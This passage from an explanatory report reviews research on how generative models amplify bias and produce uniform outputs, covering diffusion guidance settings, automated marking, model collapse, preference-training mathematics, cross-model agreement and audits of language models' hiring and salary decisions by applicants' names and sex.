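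Image generators have comparable settings. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the user's request and one without it, and a setting called the guidance scale exaggerates the difference between the two. Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on data with a known bias, such as portraits in which nearly all young people were women and nearly all old people men. They then left each model unchanged and varied only the settings for generating pictures.

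The portraits were less biased than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and more biased with strong guidance. Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls every picture towards the typical member of its category, while using few steps causes numerical errors that make the model produce rarer pictures. They did not prove either explanation, and one standard method of generating the portraits did not amplify the bias at any number of steps.

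They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer. As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to about one in 77. They did not measure the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so this result shows that the settings change the bias, but not whether the model amplified it. Picture quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing, which suggests that a user could sometimes reduce bias with little loss of quality by using fewer steps. Because the bias depends on the settings, an audit of an image generator applies only to the settings the auditors used.

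### When a group is rare in the data

A shortage of examples can amplify bias as well as lower accuracy. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied software that marks short answers in a California science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Pupils who were still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers. Human markers gave few of these pupils' answers the top mark, and those top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. The software therefore learned what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers.

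Wang and colleagues define amplification as the gap between the groups in the software's marks minus the gap in the human marks:

amplification = gap in the model's marks − gap in the data

where each gap is the percentage of fluent speakers who get the top mark minus the percentage of English learners who do. They show that this equals

(FP_fluent − FP_learner) + (FN_learner − FN_fluent)

FP (false positives) is the percentage of a whole group that wrongly receives the top mark, and FN (false negatives) is the percentage that deserves it but doesn't receive it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pupils in each group:

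| | Fluent speakers | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Top marks from human markers | 200 | 40 |
| Top answers the software misses | 20 | 16 |
| Top marks the software gives wrongly | 20 | 4 |
| Top marks from the software | 200 | 28 |

The gap in the human marks is 20% − 4% = 16 points, and the gap in the software's marks is 20% − 2.8% = 17.2 points, so amplification is 1.2 points. The formula gives the same result: (2.0 − 0.4) + (1.6 − 2.0) = 1.2. The two kinds of error cancel out for fluent speakers but not for learners.

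In this example, the software misses 40% of the learners' top answers and only 10% of the fluent speakers', yet the amplification is only 1.2 points. It is this small because the measure divides the errors by the size of the whole group, and few learners had top answers.

On five real test questions, Wang and colleagues measured amplification of 0.7 to 1.6 points, with an average of 1.2. This widened the gap in the human marks by 3.4% to 9.0%. The amplification was statistically significant for all five questions over ten training runs each. To imitate a test with few pupils, they trained the software on only 1% of the available training answers, about 1,400 per question. By their counts, this would have included roughly 5 to 25 top answers from English learners.

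If scarcity causes the amplification, adding examples should reduce it. Wang and colleagues added 20 real top answers from English learners to each training set. Amplification fell for four of the five questions, though negligibly for one of them, and rose slightly for the fifth. The results varied so much between training runs that they support the explanation only moderately. The researchers had trained a version of BERT to assign marks, so the figures may not apply to a large generative model that marks answers from a prompt. They also treated the human marks as correct, so the baseline would include any prejudice the markers had against learners' English.

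### Training on model-made text

As more of the text on the web comes from language models, new models learn more from the output of older ones. This could compound a bias. Suppose a model that links a job with men 60% of the time writes text at a temperature of 0.5. Its text will make the link 69% of the time. If a second model learns perfectly from that text and writes at the same temperature, the figure rises to 84%. A third model trained and used in the same way would raise it to 96%.

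Rare content can also disappear by chance. If 1% of biographies have some unusual feature, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a model trained only on that sample would have no examples of the feature to learn from. Researchers call the gradual loss of rare content *model collapse*. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether bias grows during this process, and whether it does so before the usual signs of collapse appear.

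The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model with half a billion parameters, and Bias in Bios, a dataset of real biographies of people in 28 occupations. They first trained the model on 27,752 of these biographies. In the "seeded" runs, the model then received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, so people had written about half of the text. In the "few-shot" runs, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. They then trained the model on its own output, had it write a new set, and repeated this for five rounds.

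After each round, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's actual occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they calculated the *equal-opportunity gap*, the percentage of men whose occupation the model identified correctly minus the percentage of women. They squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so that gaps in favour of men and of women could not cancel out.

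In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is the English original of the Global-MMLU test, and random guessing scores about 25%. The last column comes from a comparison in which the researchers kept training on the human biographies for four more rounds.

| Round | Seeded: perplexity | Seeded: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Human text: gap |
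|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.07 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 13.60 | 42.0 | 15.84 | 40.6 | 16.36 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 12.83 | 39.5 | 15.37 | 38.8 | 18.82 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 12.07 | 35.5 | 15.90 | 29.2 | 15.64 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 11.47 | 33.8 | 20.37 | 26.9 | 13.93 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 10.55 | 32.1 | 19.38 | 24.6 | 13.45 | – |

In the seeded runs, the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 by the fourth round while perplexity improved. Some occupations changed far more than the average. By the fifth round, the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, compared with 9 points at the start. Proskurina and colleagues call this *fairness collapse* and conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities visibly decline.

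The figures support only part of that conclusion. Perplexity is a poor warning sign here because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. MMLU was a useful warning sign, since it had already fallen by more than 6 points before the largest jump in the gap. The first round fits the claim better, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU barely changed, but each round has only one figure and no margin of error.

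The few-shot gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU and had become worse at identifying occupations, which may have limited how large the gap between men and women could be. Among other measures of bias, SOFA doubled over the seeded runs, while the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative (the CrowS-Pairs test) rose and fell without a trend.

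The comparison with human text is better evidence that model-made text caused the gap to grow. Further training on the human biographies also lowered the MMLU score, to 34.6, but the gap stayed between 11 and 13. In another version, the researchers trained a fresh copy of an earlier model in each round, so that damage could not build up in a single model. The MMLU score never fell below 37, but the gap still rose to between 14 and 20.

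Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than this one, and their developers don't train them only on their own output. Earlier research cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent or weaken model collapse. This may also limit the growth of bias, but the seeded runs suggest that keeping half of each document human-written is not enough.

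## Why do generative models give such similar answers?

Uniform outputs can take four forms:

- One model repeats itself. Asked ten times to summarise an accountant's CV, it produces nearly the same summary ten times.
- Different models agree. Models from several developers produce much the same summary.
- A model gives every member of a group the same views. Asked to answer as fifty different retired farmers, it gives one opinion fifty times.
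- Many institutions reach the same verdict on one person. Ten firms all turn down the same accountant.

These kinds of similarity often occur together, but none guarantees another. Two models can each give the same answer every time and still disagree, if one always picks the man and the other always picks the woman. A model can give farmers and students very different opinions while giving all the farmers the same one. Firms that share a model may reach different verdicts on an applicant because they advertise different jobs or set different cut-offs, and firms with unrelated models may all reject someone who lacks a required licence.

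A shared model is riskier for applicants when it repeats the same answer. Suppose a model draws its answers at random and passes a borderline CV half the time. If ten firms run it separately with the same prompt, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 1 in 1,024. At a temperature of zero, all ten firms get the same answer, so if one rejects the applicant, they all do.

### How preference training sharpens a majority view

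Base models usually give more varied answers than the finished products built from them, which suggests that post-training is one cause of the repetition. In one common kind of post-training, the developer trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how this training affects the model's answers when people disagree about which answer is better.

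Suppose a share p of the raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model fits a score r to each answer so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which means that r_A − r_B = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The developer then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref stands for the model's probabilities before this step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from them. The constant β sets the strength of the pull back towards the original model. The best probabilities are proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), and substituting the scores gives

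π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

So each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer.

If the original model gave both answers the same probability, this is the temperature formula again, with β in place of the temperature. A 60/40 preference and a β of 0.1 give odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces the favoured answer 98% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

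| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The original model's output probabilities do little to counter this effect. If it chose B 90% of the time, a 60% majority for A would still raise A's share to 86.5% at a β of 0.1.

The derivation is sound, but it describes the end point of training, which a developer may never reach. It also covers only two answers, and extending it to more requires assuming that a single scale of scores can represent everyone's preferences.

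Whether the sharpening is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 40% were careless, following the majority corrects their mistakes. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. But if a CV summary could equally well open with experience or qualifications, the same training removes a good alternative.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part discourages text that the original model found improbable. The other rewards spreading probability over many answers, and it gets its own weight, α. The result becomes

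π ∝ π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

If two answers start out equally likely, the one that 60% of people prefer makes up 98% of the model's answers when α is 0.1, 88% when α is 0.2 and 60% when α is 1.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on versions of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. After standard preference training, the model often gave the doctor in a short story the same name. Raising the temperature produced more names but also many non-words, while the new method added variety with much less loss of quality. In mathematics, standard training did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts per model, the new method did 10% better, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. It also brought the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closer to its actual accuracy. Quality eventually fell as α rose, so the best settings still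 favoured the majority.

Reward training can also narrow the choice between answers that earn the same score. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model learns from the answers it produces, so training more often reinforces the ones it already gives most often. Suppose a model gives one good answer 50% of the time, an equally good one 30% and a bad one 20%. If good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, the average score is 0.8, and both good answers score 0.2 above it. The push each one receives is its probability times that margin, which is 0.10 for the more common answer and 0.06 for the other, so the gap between them widens.

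Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but the push fades as bad answers disappear, because the margin shrinks towards zero. They propose dividing each answer's reward by its frequency. In a simple test with four equally good targets, standard training settled on one, while the corrected version found all four. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) also traces the narrowing to the goal of training, so a better algorithm for pursuing it would not help.

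### A taste for the familiar

Raters tend to prefer familiar wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias*. They found it in human preference datasets and link it to established results in cognitive psychology. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note that even when two answers are equally correct, raters lean towards the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability.

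Preference training can greatly amplify this mild preference. Suppose two opening lines for a CV summary are equally good, but 55% of raters choose the one that begins with "results-driven professional". If the original model used both lines equally often, the model trained with a β of 0.1 would use the preferred line 88% of the time. If the original model used that line twice as often as the other, the figure would be 94%.

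Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this and found that it worked about as well as asking only for a list of answers, and sometimes worse.

### Where in post-training variety disappears

Preference training is usually the second of three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, and after preference training they reward results that software can check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes a copy from every stage.

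They tested 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from summarising news to creative writing. For each prompt they generated 16 answers and calculated how much these differed in meaning on average. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety:

| | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
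| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for checkable results | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

In Think, which reasons at length before it answers, nearly all of the loss of variety came before preference training began, so the sharpening of majority preferences in its own training can explain very little of it. But the example answers Think was trained on came from just two other models. Both had been through post-training, so Think may have copied answers that were already uniform.

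Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the narrow range of examples. Results from Instruct partly support this. Its developer took the version of Think from after the imitation stage and trained it on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The retraining itself may also have had an effect. Versions trained only with rewards, without imitation or preference training, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

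Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because part of a base model's variety consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, an LLM judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

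The loss of variety is easy to overlook because the answers became more alike in meaning while their wording stayed as varied or became more so. A recruiter who reads ten differently worded summaries may not notice that they all make the same points.

Post-training can also make models worse at giving a different view when asked for one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when explicitly prompted to.

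A model can favour one view by default and still express another on request, so a skewed default and a failure to follow the request are separate faults. Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training, and the models that failed to express a requested view had usually also lost the ability to recognise which answer matched it. Outright refusal was rarer. Extra training in recognising the views restored much of the lost ability but left the default mostly unchanged. Commercial developers combine many aims in training, so these findings may not apply directly to their models, but they are a warning to anyone who relies on a prompt to make a model answer as a particular kind of customer.

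### Why different models agree

None of this fully explains why models from different companies give such similar answers. The best-known evidence that they do is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, with 50 answers per request from each model. It then measured how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On this measure, identical texts score 1.

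For the 25 models examined most closely, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both belong to the Qwen family.

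Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, because many developers keep their training data secret. They suggest shared data sources and the spread of model-written text as possible causes. Both are plausible. Many developers draw on the same web archives, and some train a model on another model's answers (*distillation*), as happened with Olmo 3 Think. If several companies distil from the same model, their products will probably share its habits. Typicality bias may add to the effect, since different companies' raters are likely to find the same phrases familiar.

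Reward models may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one of several equally liked answers above the others, and training would then make the generative model produce that answer more often.

### How much agreement is too much?

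A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar a varied set of answers to the same request would be. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its scores only with those for answers to different requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. The paper's current version describes that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison using many of the same answers. They took pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Pairs in that test therefore scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which is still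 an excess but a far smaller one than the original comparison suggested.

Even the most striking example is hard to judge without a human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested. Asking for originality reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

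Skobelev and colleagues compared models' answers with people's and found that some models were too varied and others too uniform. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than people are. If people split 60/40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers match 96% of the time, so the ratio is 1.85.

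They tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Gemma models' programs were too alike, and the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's.

Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. With about 3,000 survey answers or more, every median was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could move a ratio further from 1, and the ratio for the model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are accurate, because a model that turned a 60/40 split into 40/60 would also score 1.

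On questions with a correct answer, agreement is usually a good sign. If two models are each right 95% of the time about whether a CV lists a required licence, they must agree on at least 90% of CVs. The danger is shared mistakes, which Kim and colleagues studied in 2025. In a survey of opinions, the answers should vary as much as the public's. Hiring is harder to classify because nobody knows in advance who will do the job well. Agreement between models could reflect sound judgement or a shared error.

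*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that even when the correct answers are known, whether models agree more than expected depends on the baseline. For example, if two models each get 80% of questions right and their successes are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 60% chance on the rest, their results will match on 76%, although neither model has influenced the other and they share no particular weakness.

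Most earlier studies left question difficulty out of the baseline for expected agreement. Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty when they compared 72 models on 14,042 exam questions and 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so a question counts as hard if most of them get it wrong, even if they learned the same error from the same source. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the larger set of models, some similarity seemed to follow shared developers and model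 families, and they conclude that this part is real.

The choice of baseline can also hide the cases that matter most to applicants. If every model undervalues a Nigerian accounting qualification, an analysis of this kind would class CVs that list it as difficult and find no excess agreement. Every firm that relied on one of the models would still turn down accountants with that qualification.

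## Do language models treat job applicants unequally?

Most language models that researchers have tested treat applicants slightly differently because of their names. In tests of interview decisions, recent models mostly favour women and applicants with names common among Black Americans. But some models that select women for interviews more often also suggest lower pay for them.

Audits of the same model can reach different conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) cites two studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias when the model screened CVs. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

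### The first audits

Two audits found racial and gender bias in how language models assess CVs. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 score CVs under 32 names, four for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and found biases that followed stereotypes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, matched over 500 CVs with over 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. In some sets of comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time.

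However, Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which an employer might use to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description, but which do not write answers. The results depended partly on the CV's length and how common the name was in ordinary text, and they are weak evidence about chatbots that have been through post-training.

Other early audits of chat models found the opposite pattern. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten models and found seven significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models assessing applicants for teaching jobs slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

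An, Huang and colleagues then ran a much larger test, summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, in which they gave models about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored each CV from 0 to 100, as in the team's earlier paper, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). Women received higher scores than equally qualified men, while Black men received lower ones. An audit that compares only Black with White names can miss this pattern, because a one-point bonus for Black women would cancel out a one-point penalty for Black men in the average.

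Some of the reported effects also look larger than they are. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the direction of name effects changed with the model, the CV and the group, and that some standardised differences were very large. A standardised difference divides the gap between two groups by the spread of scores within them, so even a small gap produces a large value when a model gives nearly the same score every time. For example, a one-point gap on a 100-point scale is a standardised difference of 2 if the standard deviation is half a point.

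### Fourteen models under one design

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, avoided many of these inconsistencies by giving the same task to 14 models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers set the temperature to zero and prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

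Each model judged 24,024 such pairs. Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-named applicant got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The difference is 510 of the 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. To compare the sexes, 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs of men and women with names from the same racial group.

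In the table, positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names, and numbers in brackets are not statistically significant. The last column shows how often the two applicants in a Black–White pair got different answers.

| Model | Year | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
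| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | – | 6.9% |
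| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, though the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the second test favoured women.

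Names may affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but it gave different answers in almost 12% of pairs. It approved only about 13% of applicants in this test, so by the paper's figures, over 40% of the White-named applicants it approved had a Black-named twin whom it rejected, and the same was true in reverse. Some of this may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. The same model approved 45% of applicants in the test of men and women, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

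Their human benchmark is a field experiment, published in 2022, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points overall, and by 1.6 points among applications to the same employer. In percentage points, GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as real employers.

A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the approval rate. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, although it rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than White-named ones. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a gap of about 3 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names, because employers responded to so few applications. Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap between men and women is the most serious in the table relative to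 the approval rate. The model approved about a quarter of applicants, so men's impact ratio was about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, these models hired women about 14% more often than men with the same CVs. Some models from that period therefore already favoured women, and GPT-3.5-turbo may not have been typical of its generation.

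The one-word answers are another limitation. Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models they tested, while an employer might leave it on or ask for an explanation. Such choices can change decisions. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give reasons, the models hired 15% to 40% fewer people, depending on the prompt and how the CV indicated sex. The 14-model audit also used short structured profiles of applicants, which contain much less information than a normal CV.

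### An interview is not a salary

Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model three separate questions about 120 real CVs: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Women generally received higher ratings and more job offers, but five of the seven models tended to offer them less money. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries. An audit's conclusion about which gender the models favoured would therefore depend on whether it asked about hiring or pay.

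A larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), also used salary as its main measure. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and some descriptive words. For example, one CV described the applicant as an "understanding" professional and "people manager" under the name Mrs Emily Walker, and as a "technical" professional and "technical lead" under the name Mr Ryan Allen.

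Five models assessed every version in two roles. The prompt described either a recruiter who often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias, or a senior human-resources expert who used standard methods and had received fairness training. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. For some models, the gap was larger in the expert role than in the recruiter role.

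These gaps could come from the applicant's apparent sex or from the descriptive words. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and made four versions of each: a woman with the "female" wording, a woman with the "male" wording, and a man with each. They tested four of the models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table shows how much a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate with the same wording, and how much the "male" wording raised it with the same name, title and pronouns. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

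| Model and role | Male name, title and pronouns | "Male" wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | (−0.41%) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | (−0.19%) | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | (+0.45%) | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
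| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | (+0.47%) | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The wording made a difference in all eight cases, while the name, title and pronouns made a difference in four. So the headline range of 0.98% to 2.82% overstates the effect of changing only the applicant's sex. An employer could argue that a "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different work and may earn different salaries. But if women more often describe themselves as empathetic and men as decisive, the wording is a proxy for sex.

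The two large audits seem to conflict on GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview test but gave higher salaries to the male versions of the CVs. The descriptive words seem to explain most of this contradiction, since male names and pronouns did not raise the model's salary estimates. The DeepSeek and Llama models favoured women for interviews, but in the recruiter role they estimated higher salaries under male names even when the wording was the same. This fits the explanation that the direction of the bias depends on the output requested. However, the two audits may have tested different versions of the models.

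Keita and colleagues also asked for a recommendation of up to three sentences, similar to the summary a busy recruiter might read. The models used more words suggesting warmth for the female versions and fewer suggesting assertiveness, but these differences mostly followed the wording in the CV. Only one of 16 tests for an effect of the name, title and pronouns on these word choices was significant, and that effect went against the stereotype. The models therefore seem to have repeated gendered language from the CVs more than they added it. Differences between races were less consistent, and they are hard to interpret because models asked to identify the applicant's group recognised the White versions as White only 8% of the time.

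### The wording of the advertisement

The wording of a job advertisement can change how a model treats different groups, even when the applicants stay the same. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Some advertisements used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and others used cooperative words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

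Women averaged 6.72 for the assertive advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Women were therefore 0.13 points behind men with the assertive wording and 0.42 points ahead with the cooperative wording, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty for women. The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, with more sales strategists in one and more care coordinators in the other. Hiding the titles reduced the change in women's scores only from about 0.8 to about 0.7 points, so the descriptions accounted for most of the change.

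For race, the researchers compared advertisements that stressed equal opportunity with ones that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style":

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

When the job advertisement's wording changed from equal opportunity to "cultural fit", Black candidates' scores fell the most but remained slightly higher than White candidates' scores. The change mainly removed an advantage that the equal-opportunity wording had given to non-White candidates. An audit that used only one kind of advertisement would have missed this. The prompts stated each candidate's race or sex outright, which few real applicants do, and the largest of the six models had only 8 billion parameters.

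### Did post-training overcorrect?

Gaebler and colleagues suggested that the advantage for women and non-White applicants came from post-training, because developers trying to remove prejudice from their models had overcorrected. Gao and colleagues favour a similar explanation and add that the latest methods may be bringing models back towards neutrality. They cite OpenAI's models, which favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026. That trend rests on only three models, though, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in their audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

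The most direct evidence comes from comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, had 29 models choose between pairs of applicants for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than those without a disability. The advantage for women was about as large as that of an extra year of education.

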